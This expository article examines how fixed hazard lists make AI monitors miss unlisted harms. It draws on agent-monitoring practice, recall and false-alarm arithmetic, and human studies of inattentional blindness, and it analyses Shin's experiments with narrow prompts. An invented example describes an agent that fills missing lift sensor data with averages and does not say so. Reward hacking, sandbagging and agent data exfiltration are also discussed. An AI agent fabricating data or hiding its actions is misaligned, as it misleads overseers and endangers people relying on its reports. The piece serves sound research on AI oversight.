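# Fixed hazard lists in AI monitoring and the harms they miss

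## What a hazard list does in a monitor

In AI safety, a monitor is a person, program or AI model that reads a system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags those that look harmful. The people who set up a monitor usually give it a hazard list, which is a fixed, written set of harm categories to look for or report. Hazard lists are older than AI. Safety engineers, doctors and regulators all use them, and have had to ask whether people who search for listed dangers overlook others.

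Many current monitors watch agents, AI models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how this monitoring works at frontier AI companies. A separate AI model reviews the transcript of a run (the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results) and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then examine the flags and decide what to do.

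In an invented example, a property company has an agent write the monthly safety report on its lifts, and a monitor reads every transcript. The monitor's hazard list has five entries: deleting files without permission, sending internal data outside the company, exposing passwords, switching off logs, and spending money without approval. One month, nine days of sensor readings are missing for one lift. The agent fills the gap with the average of the other days and does not mention it. The report shows the lift working normally, and an engineer skips an inspection. None of the five entries applies, so the monitor returns "no violation".

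The made-up readings are an unlisted harm, a real harm that fits no category on the hazard list in use. Real lists have such gaps too. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, audited 17 safety taxonomies and child-safety tests. Of the 144 categories defined clearly enough to classify, none covers a child who tells a chatbot that someone is hurting them. Child abuse appears repeatedly in the taxonomies and tests, but as something a chatbot must not encourage or a user must not seek. Egal and Taskin also gave five invented disclosures to six consumer chatbots, and none of the 30 replies asked the open follow-up question that child interviewers recommend. That test had no comparison group with a fuller list, so it cannot show that the missing category caused the weak replies.

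Designers have two common ways to leave room for such cases. One is a catch-all category, a final entry such as "any other serious problem". The other is an open-ended instruction, which names no categories and asks the monitor to report anything harmful or unusual. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) used a catch-all in *Aegis2.0*, where 12 people labelled conversations with language models. An annotator who found no fitting category chose "Other", then picked from a set of further hazards or described the problem in free text. The researchers later sorted these answers into nine new categories, including malware, fraud and manipulation.

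### Why designers use lists

One reason to use a fixed list is that it takes less computation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of examples labelled under a predefined policy, and then runs quickly with little computation. A model that reads the written policy and reasons about each case is easier to update but needs more computation. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total compute on such reasoning. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a much lighter classifier, which has seven categories and needs little more than one token (the unit of text a language model produces) to give a "safe" verdict.

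Lists also make verdicts easier to check. A reviewer can compare a flag with the rule behind it, which is harder when the only explanation is "this looks bad". Ghosh and colleagues argue that a working product needs named categories because it usually has to explain to users why it blocked a request. Specific rules provide similar certainty in law. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write that such rules make regulators' expectations clearer to developers and are easier to enforce than broad principles, though they also go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

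It is less clear that the list itself makes judgments consistent. Annotators in Ghosh and colleagues' study agreed only about 74% of the time, even with shared categories. Software that applies written rules does at least stay consistent over a long session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, and one routine permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated monitor with a default set of block rules stopped 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. Because the test compared software with people who were clicking through prompts, it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the rules.

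Ghosh and colleagues provide more direct evidence that naming harms helps a monitor find them. When they added their nine new categories to the instructions of a guard model (a language model that judges text as safe or unsafe against a set of rules), its plain safe-or-unsafe verdicts also improved. They attribute this to one of the test sets, which contained harms, such as phishing and malware, that the shorter list did not name. The result supports longer lists, and it also suggests that the model had missed some harms because the shorter list left them out.

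More detail within a category may matter less. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) tested prompts for having a model score how badly an agent behaved, from 1 to 10. When the researchers replaced the lists of inappropriate, acceptable and borderline conduct with an instruction to use judgement, the average error fell by 0.028 points, within their margin for noise. Each prompt still named the kind of failure to look for, so the experiment does not show whether monitors catch unlisted harms.

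### Four ways to lose an unlisted harm

In the simplest case, no rule matches the harm, so the program lets the action through. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written company policies into automatic checks on an agent's tool calls. In a retail test, 40 policy violations got past the checks, and 21 of them fell under two clauses missing from the compiled rules, one on where a refund may go and one on exchanging an item for the same item. The checks still cut the violation rate 4.5-fold in retail and 26-fold in an airline test. The seven-category classifier can miss harms in the same way, because it prints "safe" whenever no category's score reaches its threshold, even though it checked only those seven categories.

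A person or an AI model can also miss a harm that they would recognise if they were looking for it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave AI models written radiology cases that contained both a nodule, or lump, in the lung and a second, life-threatening finding. One instruction was to provide "a detailed work-up of the nodule". This directs the model's work away from the second finding, though it doesn't forbid mentioning it. The five entries have the same effect on the monitor of the lift reports.

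Alternatively, the monitor may detect the harm but treat it as outside its instructions. Shin's strictest wording told the models to "report only the nodule" and not to mention anything else, so a model that leaves out a collapsed lung has followed its instructions. The finished report looks the same whether the monitor detected the harm or was not looking for it. Shin also ran every case with an open instruction to report all significant findings. This shows whether a model can report the second finding at all, but not which of the two happened under the narrow instruction. The monitor's written reasoning, if there is any, can sometimes show which.

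Last, a monitor may detect a harm that its output format cannot report. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model for agents that writes a short analysis and then a verdict. The verdict must list rule identifiers from the policy in force, or give the code "NR" if no rule was violated. During training, an identifier from outside the policy earns a reward of −1, the lowest score and the same as for a garbled answer. If an agent invented sensor readings and no rule covered this, the analysis could in principle mention it, but the correct verdict would still be "NR", and any software that reads only the verdict would pass the run. This follows from the format, but Feng and colleagues did not test for it.

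Listing a harm as a category does not help much if the flag then leads to the wrong action. Egal and Taskin point out that every classifier they audited produces a flag meant to block, filter or refuse. A system that correctly detected a child's disclosure of abuse would therefore suppress the child's message. Notifying a parent by default is not safe either, because the parent may be the person causing the harm.

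These losses need different fixes. If no rule covers a harm, the list needs a new rule, or the monitor needs a reader that can judge cases no rule describes. If the monitor wasn't instructed to check for the harm, it needs a wider instruction or a second pass with a different one. If the monitor treats the harm as out of scope, a sentence extending the scope may be enough. If the form has no place to report the harm, the simplest fix is a free-text field that somebody reads.

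### What a test built from the list leaves out

The usual measure of a monitor is its recall, the share of real harms that it flags. Suppose that a fraction u of all real harms is unlisted. Then:

overall recall = (1 − u) × recall on listed harms + u × recall on unlisted harms

As an illustration, suppose that a fraction u = 0.2 of harmful runs involve unlisted harms, and that a monitor's recall is 0.95 on listed harms and 0.10 on unlisted ones. Its overall recall is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78, but a test with examples drawn only from the list's categories would give 0.95. Out of 100 harmful runs, the monitor misses 22, of which 18 involve unlisted harms. Detecting every listed harm would raise overall recall only to 0.82, while raising recall on unlisted harms from 0.10 to 0.50 would bring it to 0.86. In practice, a test built from the list can't measure u or recall on unlisted harms,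 however large the test is.

A monitor can catch some harms that are not on its list, because a harm can trigger a neighbouring category. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a monitor that gives each text 14 separate category scores. The score for the correct category alone caught 75.3% of harmful requests, and counting a flag from any category raised this to 78.6%. Other categories therefore caught about 13% of the requests that the correct category missed. This share could well be higher for a harm with no category of its own, since the requests missed in this test were those that were hard to detect even with the correct category.

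A test can also mislead when its examples are unlike real incidents, even if every harm is on the list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that applies more than twenty block rules to coding agents. The monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the system, but 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Most of the real misses that Anthropic examined occurred because the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, not because of a gap in the rules. Anthropic also warns that a later figure, a 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks, should not be taken as the rate on real traffic. GovAI says that company testing in general is informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

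### The cost in false alarms

The choice between a hazard list and an open-ended instruction also depends on the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. Recall alone would favor the open-ended instruction. Because harmful runs are rare, small differences in the false-alarm rate produce large differences in the work of reviewing flags. If 100 of 100,000 runs are harmful, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% gives about 500 false flags, and a rate of 3% gives about 3,000.

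Suppose the monitor with the list has the lower false-alarm rate and the recall of 0.78 from above. Its reviewers find 78 real harms among some 580 flags, or about one in seven. Now suppose an open-ended instruction raises recall to 0.86 and the false-alarm rate to 3%. Reviewers then find 86 real harms among nearly 3,100 flags, or one in 36, with about 310 extra false flags for each of the eight additional harms. Reviewing those flags may be a good use of staff time if the eight harms are disasters, but not if they are minor. These figures are illustrative too, and open-ended instructions need not raise false alarms sixfold.

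Measured detection and false-alarm rates vary widely. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, measured how well prompted monitors detect two named misbehaviours: reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of its task, and sandbagging, where it underperforms on purpose. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of cases. On the 100,000 runs above, that false-alarm rate would mean about 5,000 false flags. In a sample of 10,000 real actions, Anthropic's coding monitor wrongly blocked 0.4%. It works in two steps. A quick first pass, instructed to err on the side of blocking, has a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and misses 6.6% of the real overeager actions. A slower second pass removes most of the false alarms but raises the misses to 17%.

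At the scale of a large company, even 0.4% is a lot. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from the company's own tests. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% on ten million runs would have produced 50,000 false alarms. False alarms can also burden people outside the company. Egal and Taskin note that children say "my dad yelled at me" all the time, and that a classifier sensitive enough to catch real disclosures of abuse would send thousands of ordinary complaints to child-protection services that already receive too many referrals.

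### Held-out category tests

A blind spot is hard to measure because a tester needs examples of a harm that the list does not name. A held-out category test creates the blind spot on purpose. The tester removes one kind of harm from the list, or from the training data if the monitor learned its categories from examples, and measures how often the monitor still detects it. The tester also runs the same examples with the category restored. If recall is 0.95 with the entry "exposing passwords" and 0.40 without it, omitting the entry lowered recall by 0.55. Both rounds should include harmless runs, because otherwise a monitor that flags everything would pass.

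When a test removes an entry from the hazard list, the examples of that harm must not also fall under a remaining entry. An agent that exposes a password by posting it on a public website, for example, has also sent internal data outside the company. A monitor that lists only the second harm will still catch it, so the test will overstate how well the monitor handles unlisted harms. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes one way to avoid this overlap, though it studies how harm types relate inside language models, not in monitors. To test transfer from one category to another, the researchers kept only examples of the first that did not also belong to the second, checked them by hand, and also removed overlapping examples from the test set.

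A milder precaution is to write the test categories separately from the training categories, as *Shieldstral* (2026) does. The two sets differ in naming, scope and granularity, which keeps a model from scoring well by memorising labels. They still cover similar kinds of harm, so the test doesn't measure whether the model detects a kind missing from both.

Whether a verdict is correct depends on the monitor's job. *LPG* (2026) deletes from a policy only the rule that a text violates, and counts a change of verdict to "safe" as correct because the remaining rules don't forbid the text. That standard suits a company that wants only its own rules applied, but an overseer who wants to hear about every serious harm would count the same change as a miss.

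Even a careful tester can only hold out a category that somebody has already thought of. Harms that nobody has named may be stranger than that category, or further from the remaining entries, so a held-out test may overestimate recall on unlisted harms. The test also can't estimate u, which requires someone to read a sample of runs without using the list and count the harms they find.

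## Radiologists and AI models given a narrow task

Long before AI monitors existed, psychologists ran something like a held-out category test on people. They asked volunteers to look for one thing, put something else in plain view, and asked afterwards whether they had seen it. Many had not. This is called inattentional blindness, which *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines as the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while focusing on a task.

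### The basketball film

Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, ran the best-known experiment. In it, 192 people watched a 75-second film of three players in white and three in black passing basketballs, and counted one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, a woman in a gorilla suit (in other versions, a woman with an open umbrella) walked through the players for five seconds. The viewers then answered up to four increasingly specific questions, from whether they had noticed anything unusual to whether they had seen a gorilla or a woman with an umbrella. Overall, 46% had missed her. Only one viewer who first answered no reported the event in reply to a later question.

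Among people keeping a single count of passes, 64% noticed the unexpected event, compared with 45% of those given the harder task of keeping separate counts for bounced and aerial passes. The gorilla suit was black, and 58% of the people counting the black team's passes noticed it, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's. Psychologists use the term attentional set for what a task makes a person pick out and filter out. An unexpected object is easier to notice if it resembles what the person is already looking for. A monitor may likewise be more likely to catch an unlisted harm if it resembles a listed one.

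Knowing about one surprise does not help much with noticing the next. In Smithsonian Magazine's *But did you see the gorilla*, Simons describes a 2010 sequel for viewers who expected the gorilla and watched for it so intently that they missed other unexpected events. By analogy, a safety team that adds each newly discovered harm to its hazard list may be no better prepared for the next one.

Simons and Chabris cite an earlier experiment that makes it less likely that people see the gorilla and immediately forget it. When researchers stopped a similar film as soon as the woman with the umbrella had left, 33% of viewers had noticed her, compared with 35% of those who watched to the end. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) reports more recent evidence of some awareness in people who did not knowingly see the object. "Blindness" may therefore be too strong a word,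 but an overseer who relies on the viewer's report would not learn about the object in either case.

### Radiologists searching for lung nodules

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) repeated the experiment with experts, in a study that Hults and colleagues review. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT images for lung nodules, small lumps that can be cancer. The last set included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training missed it too.

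The gorilla result might not carry over to disease, because radiologists have no professional reason to look for gorillas. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, tested this with a real scan. Fifty radiologists marked lung nodules in seven chest scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across and swollen lymph nodes. When asked afterwards about that scan, 33 of the 50 (66%) said it showed no signs of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) said it showed no swollen lymph nodes. The true miss rates may be slightly higher, because a few of those who reported seeing the abnormalities had just said they noticed nothing else of medical relevance. Williams and colleagues suspect that more radiologists missed the mass than the lymph nodes because it lay outside the chest wall, where someone looking for lung nodules has little reason to look.

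They then showed the scan to 30 other radiologists with a tick-list that named lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. Only one missed the mass and three missed the lymph nodes, and nobody ticked either one for a normal scan. This is strong evidence that naming a danger helps people find it. The size of the benefit is less clear, because the second group also worked online, saw two scans and did not have to mark dozens of nodules. The result doesn't support open-ended instructions either, because it compares a list of one entry with a list of five, and neither group was simply told to report anything serious.

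Hults and colleagues describe another case in which a named target was easier to find. In MRI scans of 60 patients with known brain lesions, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

Help with the main task can make people miss other things, though. In a 2013 experiment from the same review, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver. Those whose screen showed the outlines of important structures steered more accurately. But only one of these 15 people noticed either a stray screw or a misplaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who had a plain screen.

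Experience does not reliably protect against inattentional blindness. Williams and colleagues found no difference in years of practice or in nodule detection between the radiologists who saw the mass and those who missed it. Robson and Tangen's *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) describes earlier work in which expertise seemed to help, such as a study where skilled basketball players noticed the gorilla more often than novices. Robson and Tangen themselves found that expertise can increase inattentional blindness.

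### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists already knew of a related error called satisfaction of search, in which a reader who has found one abnormality becomes less likely to find another in the same image. Eye tracking shows that readers often look at the second abnormality and still do not report it, so the early explanation behind the name, that readers stop looking once they have found something, cannot fully account for the error. Williams and colleagues distinguish this error from inattentional blindness by what the reader was looking for. In satisfaction of search, the missed item is usually of a kind the reader had in mind, such as a second nodule, whereas no one had told the radiologists to look for the breast mass.

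The difference matters for monitors because satisfaction of search would make them miss listed harms as well as unlisted ones. Suppose the agent that writes the lift reports exposes a password and also deletes files without permission. A monitor that stops looking after it flags the password will miss the deletion, even though unauthorized deletion is on its list.

The remedies probably differ too. According to Hults and colleagues, people who score well on vigilance tests miss fewer second targets. But a meta-analysis of 38 articles found little evidence that standard measures of cognitive ability predict who notices something unexpected. Hiring more vigilant people as reviewers may therefore reduce satisfaction of search but do little about inattentional blindness. Hults and colleagues suggest addressing inattentional blindness with an additional review by people who have different expectations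 or goals.

The reviewers are also wary of the medical evidence, and found a reason for doubt in all 14 papers they examined. Several studies included two or more unexpected items in one scene, so anyone who spotted one had reason to look for others. In the breast cancer study, radiologists may have half expected other diseases, because watching for them is part of the job. Although these doubts concern why the misses happened, the radiologists still did not report the mass.

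AI monitors mostly read text, and the nearest human comparison is *Don't blink*, a study by Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021). They gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and three minutes for each. One report contained a sentence that did not belong, and physicians missed it much more often when it sounded medical. Thirty-three of 44 noticed a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, but only 10 of the other 46 noticed a normal eye examination in the middle of a description of the spine.

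The physicians in that study had a fairly open instruction, to describe any abnormalities in the reports, but this did not prevent them from leaving out the sentence about a normal eye examination. Some may have noticed it without thinking it worth writing down, and a normal result is not a danger to the patient. Kates and colleagues also had no comparison group that knew to look for the sentence.

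### Shin's experiments with AI models

Shin asked whether a narrow prompt affects AI models the way a narrow task affects people. For the main experiment, he made 64 short texts by pairing each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with each of eight life-threatening findings, such as free air under the diaphragm or a collapsed lung building up pressure in the chest. He gave each text to four models with the focused instruction (a work-up of the nodule), the exclusive one (only the nodule) and the open one (all significant findings).

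A person can be surprised only once, which is why Williams and colleagues needed a second group of radiologists. A model has no memory of earlier calls unless someone supplies it, so Shin could give the same model the same text under all three instructions. He used this to define what he calls the inattentional gap. For one text and one model:

gap = R(open) − R(task)

R(open) is 1 if the model reports the dangerous finding under the open instruction and 0 otherwise. R(task) is defined the same way for the narrow instruction. A model's gap is averaged only over the texts where R(open) = 1.

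The restriction excludes findings that the model may be unable to recognise. If a model leaves out a finding even when asked for everything, its omission under the narrow instruction is not evidence of the instruction's effect. In a later experiment with images, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported a star-shaped object in 12 of 24 images while doing another task and in 19 when asked openly. Of its 12 misses during the task, 5 were in images where it also missed the star when asked openly. The other 7 count towards the gap, which is 7/19, or 0.37.

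Psychologists measure inattentional blindness in a similar way, by comparing how many people notice an object they aren't expecting with how many notice it when looking for it is their only task. The gap between the two counts leaves out anything that would be missed in both conditions, such as a harm that a model cannot recognise under any instruction. Someone running a monitor has to worry about those harms too, because they still go unreported.

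Two AI models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding, and Shin counted it as reported only if both agreed that it was. The judges' agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.895 (the measure corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1). Both judges were also among the four models tested. Shin rescored Haiku's answers without Haiku as a judge, and no rate changed by more than 0.05. He describes no such check for GPT-4o mini.

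Under the open instruction, all four models reported the dangerous finding in almost every text. The table gives the rates under the narrow instructions and the results for the star.

| Model | Finding reported, focused instruction | Finding reported, exclusive instruction | Star reported while counting ribs | Star reported, open instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
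| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | 50% | 79% |

The lowest figures are probably somewhat too low, because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer and would have missed a warning near the end of a long one. Three weeks later, Shin reran the focused instruction and had the judges read the full answers. The two OpenAI models now reported the finding in 19% to 20% of texts, though the companies may have changed the models in the meantime, which could explain part of the rise. They still left out about four in five life-threatening findings. GPT-4o completed the assigned nodule work-up in 88% of texts and GPT-4o mini in 91%, so a test that scored only the work-up would have rated both highly.

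The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, which combined a vehicle ahead with a hazard such as a child entering the road. When told to report the status of the vehicle ahead, the models still mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of cases. They did so in 8% to 33% even when forbidden to mention anything else. Shin attributes the weaker effect to a child in the road being more striking than a finding in a radiology text. But the driving request was also simpler than a detailed work-up, so the experiment does not show which of these differences weakened the effect.

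### Longer answers, images and stronger models

Shin also varied how many questions the models had to answer about the nodule, using 24 of the radiology texts. The models always reported the dangerous finding when asked no specific question, but almost never when asked one. Haiku's rate rose from 0% with one question to 88% with three, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero throughout. Answers averaged 189 characters with one question, 1,046 with three and 1,770 with the open request. Shin concludes that reporting depends on how much a model commits itself to writing. This is plausible but unproven, because the number of questions and the length of the answers rose together. If it is right, monitors that output only a short verdict would be prone to the same omissions, though Shin did not test that format.

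The image experiment was closer to the original gorilla studies. Shin placed either a yellow star or a faint disc on one lung in 12 chest images, using every combination of object and side to make 48 pictures. One instruction was to count pairs of ribs, and the other was to describe everything in the image, "including anything unexpected or artificial". The two OpenAI models never mentioned either object while counting. The Anthropic models mentioned the star about half the time.

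The open instruction gave the models a strong hint, because an artificial object was what Shin had added. It also produced false alarms. GPT-4o was shown 11 of the images without any object and reported one in 4 of them. A later check of the files found two duplicated images and two that were not X-rays, one of them a photograph of old radiographic equipment. Leaving these out did not change the direction of any result.

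Three stronger models then read 24 of the radiology texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the dangerous finding in 0% to 9% of cases under the narrow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 never mentioned it. That result rests on only 9 usable pairs of answers for the focused instruction and 21 for the exclusive one, because GPT-5 often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned nothing.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, reported the finding in 83% to 96% of cases. One of its answers opened with "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Shin tried to suppress this by instructing the model not to mention any other finding or safety caveat and telling it that doing so would count as failure. Opus 4.8 still reported the finding in 96% of texts.

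General capability does not explain this pattern. GPT-4o did no better than the much smaller GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5 did no better than either. Shin suggests that companies weigh following instructions against reporting dangers differently in training. This is a guess, because he had no access to the training methods, but the companies could check it.

### Is the model only obeying?

A sceptic could say that Shin measured obedience and called it a perceptual failure. Shin replies that the human experiments work the same way. People miss the gorilla because somebody told them to count passes, so in both cases an instruction narrows what gets reported. He adds that obedience increases the danger, because the more faithfully a model carries out a badly chosen task, the more reliably it leaves out whatever the task doesn't cover.

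This is a good answer for someone who relies on the report, but it is weaker as a comparison between models and people. After the film, Simons and Chabris asked viewers directly whether they had seen a gorilla, and those who had missed it still said no. The radiologists who missed the breast mass also said no when asked directly, so they were not holding back something they knew.

After the models gave their narrow answers, Shin did not ask whether they had seen anything else. If GPT-4o had then reported a collapsed lung, that would have meant it had withheld the finding rather than missed it.

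How far obedience explains the results also depends on the instruction. It easily explains the zeros under the exclusive wording. But a request for a detailed work-up of a nodule does not forbid reporting other findings, and *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review of research on how clinicians read images, notes that radiologists are typically expected to report clinically significant findings outside the purpose of an examination. The wording of the request would not excuse a human expert who left out a collapsed lung. The models also differed greatly under identical wording, so the wording alone did not determine what they left out.

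A monitor that behaves like Opus 4.8 would be useful to an overseer who wants to hear about every serious harm, but less welcome to a company that needs its monitor to stay within a policy. Medicine has a similar dispute over incidental findings. Many need no treatment, and according to the same review, reporting them can cause needless worry and medical care, while failing to report one that matters can lead to a malpractice suit.

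### From a narrow task to a list of harms

Shin varied how narrow a task was rather than varying a hazard list, and the two may have different effects. A request for a nodule work-up includes no instruction to look for dangers, whereas a monitor with a list of five harms is already looking for harm. The monitor might extend its search to a sixth harm without being told to, or it might treat the list as complete. Shin's results don't show which is more likely.

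His texts could support a closer test. A researcher could give a model a list of seven of the eight life-threatening findings, ask it to flag any that appear, and measure how often it reports the eighth. Repeating this until each finding has been left out once would be a proper held-out category test, with a list of all eight as the comparison.

Another reason for caution is that every radiology text in Shin's main experiment contained a nodule, so the models always had something to find first. The omissions could therefore include a machine version of satisfaction of search. Texts without a nodule would help to separate this from the effect of the narrow task. Shin's texts are also short and state the dangerous finding in words, whereas a monitor of agents has to pick a harm out of a long record of tool calls. An open instruction is unlikely to bring the monitor's recall close to 100% there.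 In agent transcripts, AI judges have missed a cheat until someone told them about it.

The study has a single author, and no doctors scored the answers, though Shin spot-checked the AI judges' decisions. The 64 texts come from only eight nodule descriptions and eight findings, so they carry less information than 64 unrelated cases would. When Shin allowed for this, the plausible range was 0% to 23% for GPT-4o's 8%, and 33% to 73% for Haiku's 53%. Both ranges are far below the open rate. The choice of models is a bigger limitation, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024 and were old when Shin tested them in June 2026, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 differed enough to show that one model's result poorly predicts another's.

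Shin cites a similar finding by Yan and colleagues (2025), who gave models that handle both images and text requests with a hidden flaw, such as a reference to an object missing from the picture. The models tended to carry out the request without mentioning the flaw, although they could detect it when explicitly prompted. The flaws were in the requests themselves rather than dangers in the material under review, so the study supports the general pattern but doesn't repeat Shin's test.

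### A second model with an open question

Hults and colleagues suggested adding a reviewer with different goals, and Shin's last experiment tried an AI version of this. GPT-4o mini wrote a narrow report on each of 24 radiology texts and never mentioned the dangerous finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report and the original text, with an open-ended instruction to flag any clinically critical finding the report had left out. It caught all 24 omissions, and did so again every time Shin repeated the experiment.

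Shin also ran the critic on 24 texts with a nodule and nothing else critical, because a critic that flagged every report would have scored just as well. It raised a false alert in three of them (12%), or in four if one judge's word is enough. It did not invent an acute illness in any of the three. In one, it disputed the report's classification of the nodule and its recommended follow-up. In the other two, it objected that the report had left out reassuring statements, such as that something was absent or stable.

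With so few texts, both results are uncertain. Even if the 24 texts were independent, a standard 95% interval would run from 86% to 100% for the share of omissions caught and from about 3% to 32% for false alerts.

The critic was a different model from the one that wrote the report and had a different instruction. The instruction probably mattered more than the change of model, because GPT-4o mini itself reported nearly every dangerous finding when Shin asked it an open question. A second model may still help where the first cannot recognise a harm at all, but these texts were too easy to test that.

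The result also fits poorly with another of Shin's arguments, that no deployed system has the resources to examine every input without a narrow task. The critic does roughly that with one more model call per report. This adds little computation for short texts, but it would add more for agent transcripts, which can be very long.

Reviewing the alerts may cost more than running the critic. Suppose one scan in 100 contains a critical finding that the narrow report leaves out. Among 10,000 scans, a critic with the rates from Shin's test would catch all 100 omissions and raise about 1,240 false alerts, so roughly one alert in 13 would be real. A hospital might accept that many false alerts to catch collapsed lungs, especially if a doctor can dismiss an alert that disputes a nodule's classification in a few seconds. The same false-alert rate would be much harder to accept for agent runs, because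 serious harms there are far rarer than one in 100.

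## Fault trees with missing branches

Before any monitor uses a hazard list, the people who write and approve it can misjudge how much it leaves out. Psychologists have studied this misjudgement with fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to work out how a system can fail.

A fault tree starts with a failure at the top, such as a leak of radioactive waste, and branches downward into its possible causes, then into their causes. Symbols called gates connect the levels. An "or" gate means any one cause is enough to produce the event above it, while an "and" gate means all the causes must occur together, as when a pump and its backup both fail. Engineers estimate a probability for each cause at the bottom and use these to calculate the probability of the failure at the top. If an "or" gate joins two independent causes with probabilities of 2% and 3%, the event above them has a probability of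 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%. If the engineers didn't think of the second cause, they would calculate 2%, because leaving out a cause has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and NASA came to see the importance of fault trees after it lost the space shuttle Challenger. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives an example of what experts can overlook. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. A fault tree that treated the five systems as independent would have made their joint failure look almost impossible.

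### A car that fails to start

The same three psychologists had already tested whether people notice that a fault tree is incomplete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism. Each listed specific causes. The battery branch, for example, included lights left on. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

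Ninety-three college students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Every group's instructions included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system (19.5%), the ignition (14.4%) and mischief (5.1%). Students whose tree lacked those three branches should have put these failures under "all other problems", raising that category from 7.8% to 46.8%. It rose only to 14.0%, which is 16% of the expected increase. The rest went to the branches that were still visible. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9%, and that of other engine problems from 7.6% to 11.6%.

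The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned tree.

| Group with the pruned tree | Missing branches | "Other" on full tree | "Other" on pruned tree | Expected on pruned tree | Missing share that moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
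| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Expertise seems to have helped the mechanics more than Slovic and colleagues conclude. They call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, but in their data the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students with the same tree. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a CIA book on errors of judgement, also describes the effect as much greater in non-mechanics. The groups of mechanics were small, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

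The "expected" figures are based on the assumption that the people with the full tree were right. Nobody compared the estimates with repair records, so the experiment shows that the groups' answers were inconsistent but not which were closer to the truth. People with the full tree may have overestimated its named branches. Another result from 1978 makes this plausible: when Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people judged it more important, although it covered the same causes. Similarly, a safety team could make data leaks look like a larger part of its problem by splitting that entry on its hazard list into two.

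In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree judged a car less likely overall to fail to start than people who saw the full tree did. If hazard lists have the same effect, a short list would lead the people who approve a system to see the whole system as safer, as well as to underestimate the hazards left off the list.

### Competing explanations

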